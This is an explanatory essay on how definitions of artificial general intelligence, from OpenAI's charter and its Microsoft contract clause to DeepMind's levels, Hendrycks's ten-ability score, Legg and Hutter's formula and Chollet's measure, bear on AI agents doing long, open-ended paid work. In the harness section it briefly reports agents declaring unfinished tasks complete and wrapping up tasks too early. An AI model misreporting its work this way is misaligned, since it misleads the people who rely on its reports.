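# What an AI system would need to do open-ended paid cognitive work on its own, and how definitions of AGI frame the question

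## What the question asks

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with roughly human breadth of ability. Researchers adopted the term in the early 2000s, and several of the largest AI companies have since made AGI their stated goal, but they do not agree on what would count as reaching it. Much of the disagreement is about which abilities an AI system would need to do long, loosely specified, economically valuable cognitive work without a person directing it.

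A researcher might ask an AI system a hard biology question, such as why tumours that shrink under a drug so often become resistant to it. The answer is in the published literature and fits on a page, and a specialist could check it in ten minutes. The researcher might instead tell the system only to "find a treatment for this disease" and then leave it alone for three years.

Both are cognitive tasks, meaning the work is thinking rather than handling objects. Common definitions of AGI have drifted towards a practical boundary, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* as whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Finding a treatment requires laboratory experiments, but a person at a computer can design them and pay a contract laboratory to run them.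 The thinking can therefore be separated from the physical work, at least in principle.

Both tasks are also economically valuable, because people are paid to do them. But when a company pays for the translation of a contract, it knows beforehand what a finished job looks like. The treatment request is an open-ended task, meaning that nobody has fully specified its goal, method or finishing point in advance. A human team would have to decide along the way whether a drug counts if it only slows the disease or helps only a tenth of patients, whether to start from existing drugs or from the biology, and whether the job is over after a good result in mice. The team would probably get some of these decisions wrong at first.

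Working alone for three years also requires autonomy, which means carrying a task from start to finish without a person choosing the steps or correcting the course. Autonomy and open-endedness can each exist without the other. A chess program plays a whole game by itself, but the rules fully define its goal and when the game is over. A scientist who uses a chatbot to help look for a treatment has an open-ended task, but she directs the work herself.

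An AI system can work on its own and still ask its client questions. *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes a demonstration in which OpenAI had two of its models build a job-search website for someone changing careers. The older model worked for 13 minutes and 15 seconds and delivered a finished site. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, stopped after 20 seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. A good human contractor would ask that too, and the client would not be doing the contractor's work by answering. Over three years, their roles would be harder to separate, because a client who answers enough questions about aims ends up choosing the steps.

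A system's performance on the tumour question is a poor guide to its performance on the treatment request. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes systems that answer expert-level science questions but still have trouble recovering from basic errors in longer workflows. Workflows have become longer since the report was written in February. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who had early access to GPT-6 Astra, said the model could work on one job for several days, according to Huxiu. That is much longer than a single answer takes, but a small fraction of three years.

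### From model to agent

Nearly every system in this debate has a large language model at its core, a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, piece by piece. Developers train the model by running it on enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. They then adjust the weights further to refine the model for particular kinds of task, which they call post-training. After that, the weights normally stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, no matter how many people use it or what they tell it.

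The context changes during use. It consists of the text and other input the model can draw on at a given moment, including the user's question and everything the model has written in reply so far, so the model can build on its own earlier sentences. Developers make use of this by having models spend extra computing power writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues attribute large recent gains in mathematics, software engineering and science to this technique. However, the context has a size limit, and its contents are lost after use unless something saves them.

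A model on its own can answer the tumour question but cannot order a reagent. For that it needs a harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, passes on its notes and controls what it keeps between steps. The model and harness together make an agent. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* describes an agent as a system that repeatedly calls the model inside an environment. *Agent Harness Engineering*, by the software engineer Addy Osmani, describes this cycle, in which the model reasons, acts through a tool, observes the result and then starts again.

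For the treatment request, one turn of the cycle might start with the harness placing the researcher's instruction in the context, along with a description of the available tools, such as a search engine for scientific papers and a program that runs code. The model writes a line of reasoning and then a request to search for genes linked to the disease. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then uses the updated context to write its next request, perhaps for an analysis of the three most promising genes. Nobody wrote this sequence of steps beforehand. The arrangement is suitable for open-ended work because each choice depends on the results of earlier ones.

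Over three years, those search results would overflow any context many times. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the standard remedies. The harness can have the model summarize the context and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. It can also let the model write notes to files and reread them later, or delete old search results to make room. *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that all of these require deciding what to discard before anyone knows what later steps will need. A failed experiment that looked irrelevant in the first month may explain a puzzle in the thirtieth. Anthropic's design therefore keeps a complete log outside the context for the model to consult, though the model still has to work out which part to look at.

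Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an agent working across sessions to a software project staffed by engineers in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. The comparison is apt, and it shows how much an agent's position differs from an employee's. The work changes a scientist who spends three years on a disease, giving her hunches she could not fully write down. An agent with fixed weights begins its last session with the same model as its first, plus whatever the files contain. According to Osmani's *Long-running Agents* (2026), an agent limited to a single session tends to forget, declare unfinished tasks complete, or reintroduce a bug it fixed nine turns earlier.

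An agent consists of a model and the software that runs it, and it is easy to credit or blame the wrong one for a result. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports an example from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the rules and the goal without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score was therefore largely due to the software rather than a limit on the model's ability.

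Parts of a harness can also become unnecessary when a new model lacks the faults they correct. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so its engineers built resets into the harness to prevent this. The next model they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, did not have this tendency, and the resets were no longer needed. A claim that "AI cannot do" a long task therefore needs to specify the date, the model and the harness.

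### Where the term came from

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), which argued that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing could set off an arms race too fast for diplomacy to contain. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, wanted a term for machines that could replace people throughout a war economy. He meant systems at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge" and to stand in for a human mind in almost any industrial or military operation, from organising a mine to planning a battle. He did not require them to be conscious or to resemble a brain.

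Gubrud's wording contains two criteria that later writers separated. The first is whether the machine can take over the jobs. The second, suggested by the word "acquire", concerns how the machine gets its knowledge. Gubrud had no reason to choose between them because he assumed that a machine fit to run a factory would meet both.

Hardly anyone noticed the paper, and a separate group arrived at the same phrase about five years later. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel thought it too provocative because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he explained in MIRI's 2013 interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane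 Legg, who had once worked for him, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence".

Goertzel did not much like the phrase, but he liked the other candidates less. "Strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, implied that everyone else's AI was weak, and philosophers already used it for a thesis about whether machines have minds. The new phrase also echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer from positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Gubrud's earlier use came to light only later. According to Huxiu, he said in an online discussion around 2005 that he had used the phrase in 1997, and Legg remembers the group responding by asking, roughly, who he was.

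The name caught on because some researchers were unhappy with the direction of their field. Mitchell told Scientific American that it appealed to those who thought the field had become too focused on single tasks such as chess, where IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Garry Kasparov, and who wanted to return to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI research at the time, heard the name as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing serious work and those wasting their time. She notes that some of the supposedly narrow work, including game-playing, later helped advance the field as a whole.

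For some years, few people outside a small community used the term "AGI". Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, that "people thought you were a nutcase" if you talked about building thinking machines in the 1990s, and the embarrassment lingered. A profile on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, describes Demis Hassabis stalling mid-sentence at a talk in August 2010 before he could bring himself to say "AGI". That same year, Hassabis founded the company DeepMind with Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, which brought the term from conferences into business. OpenAI wrote the term into its charter in 2018.

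In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Scientific American reports that common definitions of AGI later narrowed to tasks that need only a computer, as it became clear that robots would keep struggling with physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs.

For a while, the term AGI also mattered legally. According to Huxiu, under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its rights to later technology once OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI, but the contract did not define AGI. The two companies added a profit threshold in 2023 and a check by independent experts in October 2025. In April 2026, they replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates.

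Episodes like this lend some support to the argument in *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) that definitions of AGI mostly suit either the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. The argument is hard to dismiss as a criticism of the label. It has less force against the question about work, because whether an agent left alone for three years produces a treatment does not depend on what anyone calls the agent.

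### Two families of definition

Under a performance definition, a system counts as AGI based on what it can do now, such as paid work or tests of human abilities. Under a learning definition, it counts based on how efficiently it acquires new knowledge and skills. OpenAI's charter uses a performance definition, which requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, focuses on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *Artificial general intelligence*, an overview by the engineering body IEEE, lists both substitution for human workers and learning from as little data as humans need among the criteria still in dispute.

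Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on whether the definition measures performance or learning. Suppose a developer trained a model on detailed records of all of today's occupations until it matched good professionals in nearly all of them, but the model needed a million examples to learn anything new. It would meet a performance definition and fail a learning definition, and that failure would start to cost money as soon as the occupations changed. A bright sixteen-year-old is the reverse case, because she learns quickly from a few examples but cannot yet do most paid jobs.

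Experts looking at real systems split in much the same way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models because, though they were inarticulate, the range of things one could ask of them had become open-ended. Joscha Bach, another early figure in the AGI community, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the whole internet first. They hardly disagree about what the models do, but Agüera y Arcas is considering the range of their output and Bach the amount of data they needed to learn from. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition, as the AGI Society pointed out, so no one could tell which kind of achievement they meant.

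The results for GPT-6 Astra don't clearly support either family of definitions. It scored 99.9% on ARC Prize's test of adapting to unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize cautions that a near-perfect score on that test doesn't prove AGI, though someone who defines AGI by the ability to learn might treat it as decisive. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer for ordinary tasks, OpenAI reports a score of 72.6%. Any single test measures only part of what a definition of AGI requires.

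Long projects also make the two families harder to separate. METR's *AGI*, a short briefing by a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, defines AGI by performance, as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, "including complex, months-long projects". Nobody can train a system beforehand on what its own experiments will reveal in the second year, so an agent that finishes such a project must have learned a good deal along the way. It might do this entirely through notes and logs, without any change to its weights. If that is enough, a performance test with sufficiently long projects already covers the learning that the work requires. Otherwise, an agent could do well on every shorter job and still stall partway through the three-year project.

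## Definitions by performance: paid work and human abilities

The best-known performance definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Checking a real system against this definition requires settling several questions that OpenAI left open, and each answer can change the result.

### Which work, and better than whom

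"Work" includes physical jobs such as nursing and roofing, so an AI without a body might never meet the definition if it is read literally. People who use the definition often narrow it. Fortune (2025), for example, paraphrases it as doing most economically valuable cognitive tasks as well as a human or better. This leaves out physical work and also lowers the standard, because the AI only has to match people.

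"Most" needs a way of counting. Imagine an economy of 100 workers in three occupations, all of which need only a computer.

| Occupation | Workers | Weekly hours each | Hourly pay | Share of jobs | Share of hours | Share of wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translators | 60 | 10 | $20 | 60% | 27% | 12% |
| Bookkeepers | 30 | 40 | $20 | 30% | 55% | 24% |
| Lawyers | 10 | 40 | $160 | 10% | 18% | 64% |

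An AI that outperforms only the translators is AGI if we count jobs, although it covers less than an eighth of what employers pay for. Outperforming only the bookkeepers is enough if we count hours, and outperforming only the lawyers is enough if we count wages.

The charter's phrase "economically valuable" suggests weighting work by wages, but wages change once the AI is on the market. Suppose the AI outperforms lawyers and the price of legal work falls by 90%. Legal work then drops from 64% of spending to 15%, and a system that counted as AGI no longer does, even though it performs no worse. Fixing the weights at a date before the AI came into use would avoid this problem, but the charter doesn't specify a date.

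Jobs also consist of many tasks, so an AI's share of the work depends on whether tasks or whole jobs are counted. Suppose an AI does four-fifths of the hours in each occupation better than people do, but cannot calm an angry client or spot a forged document. It does most of the work under any of the three weightings if tasks are counted, but it does no whole jobs, because every employer still needs the person. The words "highly autonomous" suggest that OpenAI meant whole jobs, which is also the reading relevant to the three-year search for a treatment. The Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, comes closer to this reading than a test of separate tasks, though freelance projects are a small part of all paid work.

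The charter does not specify which humans the AI has to outperform. Most adults cannot translate a Japanese contract, so an AI that beats a randomly chosen adult at it has achieved little. In his early 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd points out that employers hire specialists, not random people. He takes the charter to mean that you would rather hire the AI than a human for almost any job. This reading is much stricter than the charter's word "most", which 51% would satisfy.

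The definition also leaves out cost. A bookkeeper in the invented economy earns $800 a week. An AI that keeps better books using $3,000 of computing power a week outperforms her, but hardly anyone would buy it. When Todd lists the kinds of AI he considers most important, he requires that the AI cost no more than a skilled human. He also excludes work that people value partly because a human does it.

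### The clause in the Microsoft contract

These gaps did little harm in a mission statement, but they became a problem when OpenAI and Microsoft made money depend on the term. Software developer Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) traces the wording to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner in selling them. According to Fortune, until October 2025 OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, at which point Microsoft's rights would lapse. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early.

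In 2023 the companies agreed on a definition of AGI that looked easier to measure. The Information reported in December 2024, in a passage quoted by Willison, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same reporting slightly differently, adding a requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Under that version, the earlier questions about "most" and "humans" would have remained.

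The figure was also imprecise, because a system needed only the ability to generate the profits, and someone would have had to estimate whether it had that ability. OpenAI was losing money at the time and, according to The Decoder, did not expect an annual profit before 2029. Profit is also a poor sign of general ability. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) object in *A Definition of AGI* that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. A very capable system might also never earn much if competitors quickly copied it.

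On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft under which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The agreement also reduced how much depended on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Three terms still depended on the decision: the revenue OpenAI shared with Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud service, and Microsoft's access, until 2030 at the latest, to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

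In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the related process had not changed. Two months later they rewrote the deal again. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported this. By then OpenAI was giving the term less prominence elsewhere too. The heise online article *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes a new set of principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as less about a future AGI and more about the present.

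The companies had strong incentives to find a workable test and the legal resources to draft one, but they agreed on calendar dates instead. This suggests that the charter's wording was never precise enough to settle a dispute, though a workable test may still be possible.

### A grid in place of a threshold

In 2023 Shane Legg, who had proposed the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier, and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Levels of AGI". The paper replaced the single threshold with a grid. As Todd explains it, one dimension is generality, or how many tasks a system can do, and the other is how well it does them. The chess computer Deep Blue was strong but narrow. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, was perhaps general but weak, since people could ask it to write almost anything but it usually wrote badly.

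The DeepMind researchers compared AI with people skilled at the task. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the 50th percentile of skilled people over a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "expert" AGI reaches the 90th percentile, and a superintelligent system outperforms everyone. In translation, the competent level means doing at least as well as the median skilled translator. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning and self-evaluation. A system that drafts excellent contracts but cannot tell when a draft is wrong would fall short on self-evaluation.

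It is unclear how wide "a wide range" has to be, and Todd accepts that any cut-off is arbitrary. The grid still improves on a yes-or-no definition, because people who disagree about the cut-off can agree on where a system falls on the grid. A 2025 update of the paper placed the systems of the time at "emerging AGI", the level below "competent".

### Ten abilities and one score

Hendrycks and colleagues addressed the missing list of tasks by defining AGI as a system whose range of mental abilities, and skill in each, at least match those of "a well-educated adult". They took their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory by giving large numbers of people many different mental tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. Each group points to a broad ability, such as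 reasoning or memory, which contains narrower ones. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues started with a version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities, dropped six that are physical or sensory, such as touch and smell, and derived ten domains from the rest.

Each domain is worth 10 points, and an AI that earns all 100 counts as AGI. The researchers describe what a system must be able to do and give examples instead of a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test it with the best material available. They examined OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and GPT-5, from 2025.

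| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
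| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer from stored knowledge without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Decide which shape is the same one rotated | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

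A third of the 30-point gain came from seeing and hearing, on which GPT-4 scored zero. Another 13 points came from reasoning and mathematics. The score for long-term memory storage stayed at zero, though its test items resemble ordinary office requests. In one, the user asks the system to format a balance sheet to a new standard they discussed earlier in the week. A human assistant who failed at this every week would soon lose the job, even if she were good at mathematics.

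The equal weights give odd results for individual skills. Planning is worth one point out of 100, and so is adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback on one's guesses. Moving a mouse pointer quickly and accurately, for instance to draw as many circles as possible in 20 seconds, is also worth one point, although planning and adaptation matter far more in the three-year search for a treatment. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and explain that they set out to measure human-level ability, not to predict which jobs AI will take over.

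*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, points out that Hendrycks and colleagues leave autonomous agency out of their definition and do not state whether a system only needs to perform well when prompted. A model could therefore score 100% on tasks that an examiner hands over one at a time and never have to decide what to do next.

The 57% score is for a model from August 2025 and is not a measure of GPT-6 Astra. A year later, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November 2026, uses the same scores.

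Adam Khoja, one of the definition's co-authors, tried to estimate how soon AI systems would gain the remaining points. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) go through the gaps in turn and expect ordinary engineering to close nearly all of them. On MindCube, a test of keeping track of one's position in space, the score rose from 38.8% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 59.7% for GPT-5. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that much of the shortfall in reasoning scores comes from problems with vision. When an engineer enlarged the picture puzzles in the ARC-AGI test without changing their logic, the models did much worse, which a failure of pure reasoning would not explain.

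Long-term memory storage is the exception. Khoja and Hiscott think it needs a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to their article, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### What the average hides

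If an AI scored full marks in nine domains and zero in long-term memory storage, its total score would be 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend reporting all ten domain scores alongside the total.

Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, goes further and changes the way of averaging. An ordinary average lets a high score in mathematics make up for a low one in memory. Fourati replaces it with a family of averages in which a number *p* controls how far this is possible. For ten scores *s*₁ to *s*₁₀, the average is

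*M*(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10]^(1/*p*)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary average, which Fourati puts at 58% for GPT-5. The one-point difference from the original is consistent with using a working-memory score of 50% instead of 40%. With *p* = 0.5, one takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. Low scores then count for more, and GPT-5 gets 50%.

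As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product. A single zero would make the product zero, so Fourati replaces GPT-5's memory score of zero with one-millionth, which gives a result of 16%. With *p* = −1, the formula becomes the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The reciprocal of one-millionth is a million, which is so much larger than the other nine terms that the result rounds to 0%. Fourati's final measure is the average result as *p* runs from −1 to 1, which is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

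The 24% depends heavily on how close to zero the memory score is. If GPT-5 had scored 1% in long-term memory storage, the ordinary average would have risen by 0.1 percentage points, while Fourati's measure would have risen from 24% to about 36%. A harness that saves notes to files might well achieve that 1%, since one test item is recalling a shopping list from earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues would not want to give it much credit, because they think such workarounds mask the gap. But an employer hires the model and harness together, so the notes count for her if they get the job done.

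Fourati's formula also treats all ten domains as equally essential. A deaf chemist who has full marks in everything except auditory processing, where she scores zero, has an ordinary average of 90% but gets about 38% on Fourati's measure. The AI with amnesia gets the same two scores. Yet the chemist could lead the search for a treatment, while the AI would struggle to remember in its second year why it had abandoned a compound in its first. Fourati is right that an average can hide a fatal gap, but which gaps are fatal depends on the work, so no formula applied to the ten scores alone can identify them.

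As supporting evidence, Fourati notes that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, where the strongest version scored about 18%. This is weak support because the 24% and 18% figures measure different things on different scales and could easily be close by coincidence.

### The argument that current models already qualify

In a comment in Nature, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his University of California San Diego colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that these definitions set the bar too high, and that by reasonable standards large language models already are AGI. Erika Johnson's account for the university quotes Chen's observation that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. We still regard individual humans as generally intelligent, so the four argue that a machine should only have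 to meet the standard we apply to a person, which is real competence in a broad range of domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning.

Chen and colleagues also answer the usual objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models make things up, they reply that people have false memories and biases. To the objection that models have no bodies, they reply that the physicist Stephen Hawking worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They set out three tiers of evidence rather than one decisive test. The lowest is holding an adequate conversation, and in a 2025 experiment people took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The middle tier includes gold-medal performance at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. They hold that the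 best models have passed the lower two tiers, and that it would be unfair to insist on the highest.

The argument works well against anyone who demands perfection, because a standard that disqualified a machine for one hallucination would also disqualify a person for one false memory. Chen and colleagues also reasonably object that the industry mixes profitability into its standards for intelligence, as the $100 billion threshold shows.

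The more serious objection is that models' abilities are uneven. Todd, replying to similar claims made online, argues that the models of early 2026 were superhuman at some things and worse than almost all humans at others, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, learning from experience over more than about a week, and knowing how confident to be in a statement. Some of this has dated quickly, since by September GPT-6 Astra could work on a single job for several days, but the general objection still stands. People have gaps too, but different people have different ones, so a company can cover for a chemist who is bad at budgets by hiring someone who is good at them. Adding more copies of a model does not fill its gaps, because every copy has the same ones.

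Chen and colleagues could reply that a person with severe amnesia may still be highly intelligent. This seems right, but it doesn't help much with the question of autonomous work, because few people would put that person in sole charge of a three-year project. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues themselves hold that the growing autonomy of AI systems adds nothing to their intelligence. By their standard, a model could be AGI and still need a scientist to choose every step in the search for a treatment.

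## Definitions by efficient learning

Learning definitions of AGI focus less on what a system knows than on how it handles tasks it wasn't prepared for. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, traces this distinction to two founders of AI. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1968 that AI was about making machines perform "tasks that would require intelligence if done by humans". John McCarthy, as the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo later paraphrased him, wanted machines to do "tasks they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

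In a 2025 talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, Chollet linked Minsky's view to automation and economic impact, and sided with McCarthy. He compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. Existing skills can be enough to translate a contract, but a search for a new treatment soon requires going beyond them.

The contrast simplifies the history, since McCarthy himself thought general ability would come from better databases of knowledge. But the choice it describes is old. Chollet quotes Friedberg, an early researcher on learning machines, who wrote in 1958 about getting a machine to "practice a profession or direct an organization". Friedberg thought people would have to either work out exact instructions for these activities or build a machine that could manage without them.

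### Legg and Hutter's formula

Five years after suggesting the name "artificial general intelligence", Shane Legg helped to write a formula for intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, condensed dozens of earlier definitions into one, the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then expressed it mathematically:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) · *V*(*π*, *μ*)

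Here *π* is the agent and *μ* is an environment, meaning anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a game or a simulated factory. The rewards in an environment never add up to more than 1, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward there. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a program can describe, and the result, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

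There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all count equally. The factor 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. For example, someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

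Suppose there were only two environments, a simple one that takes 4 bits to describe and a complex one that takes 12, with weights of 1/16 and 1/4096. A specialist that earns the full reward in the complex environment and nothing in the simple one has a universal intelligence of about 0.0002. A generalist that earns 0.5 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one has about 0.03, more than a hundred times as much. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank the chess computer Deep Blue below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

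The formula has no term for learning, but an agent must learn in order to score well. It enters each environment without knowing which one it is in, and any reward it misses while finding out lowers its total. The amount of computing it uses doesn't affect its score. Legg and Hutter consider limits on resources "either superfluous, or wrong" in a definition of intelligence. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems like a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.

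Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test hard to build. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher. Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for highly capable agents as long as the language is simple, but they admit they have no elegant solution.

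*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor. They do have to weight the environments somehow, but simplicity is an awkward weighting for assessing whether a system can do paid work. A full description of a human disease, for example, would be so long that its weight in the sum would be practically zero.

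Chollet objects to measuring ability across all possible environments because human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but much worse at finding the longest route. He therefore limits his own measure to a chosen range of tasks, which for human-like AI is the range that people can learn.

### Chollet's measure

Chollet objects to tests of skill mainly because developers can give a system skill through built-in knowledge or training data. With unlimited examples, a program can master a video game by looking up the most similar situation it has seen, but what it has stored is useless for anything else. We can infer that a person who plays chess well has a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess, but we can't infer this about Deep Blue, because its programmers supplied its knowledge of the game.

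His measure therefore compares the skill a system reaches with the information it needed to get there:

*I* = average over tasks of [*ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*)]

*θ* is the skill level at which we call a task solved, and *ω* is the value we place on solving it. *C* is a course of training, and *p*(*C*) is the probability that the system goes through it. The sum covers only courses that bring the system up to *θ*, so a system that often fails to learn the task scores lower.

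Chollet measures the remaining three quantities against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge, *P*, is the share of that program's information that the system contains before training. Experience, *E*, is the relevant new information it receives during training. Information that the system fails to absorb counts again when the system receives it again, so *E* can exceed 1.

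Generalisation difficulty, *GD*, is the share of the solution that is still missing given the untrained system and the simplest program that gets every training example right. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. Suppose the training examples are −0.75, which is "false", and 0.15, which is "true". The simplest rule that fits both is "true if above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stored both examples and copied the answer of the nearer one would have been right. A harness that deletes old search results likewise risks discarding information it may need later.

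Suppose three systems become equally good at managing a laboratory's stock of chemicals. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *ω* and *θ* both be 1, and let each system have only one possible course of training.

| System | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalisation difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| Well-prepared system | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

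The slow learner starts with the same knowledge as the quick learner and reaches the same skill, but its result is a tenth as high because it needed much more experience. The well-prepared system needs the least training of the three, yet its result is no higher than the slow learner's because its developers had built in most of the answer, leaving it little to generalise. A laboratory manager who saw only the finished work could not tell the three apart until something changed, such as a new class of chemicals arriving with its own storage rules.

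Like Legg and Hutter's measure, Chollet's depends on shortest programs, so it is no easier to calculate exactly. He recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, because quantifying everything a system knows would be impractical.

### The efficient learner and the artificial scientist

Chollet later co-founded ARC Prize, whose technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to learn "any skill a human can" with the same efficiency as people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* calls automating most economically valuable work a useful goal but "an incorrect measure of intelligence". The Decoder reported that Chollet, defending the test in 2026, took "general" to mean able to face any new task without special preparation or hand-crafted instructions, rather than trained for a wide range of tasks.

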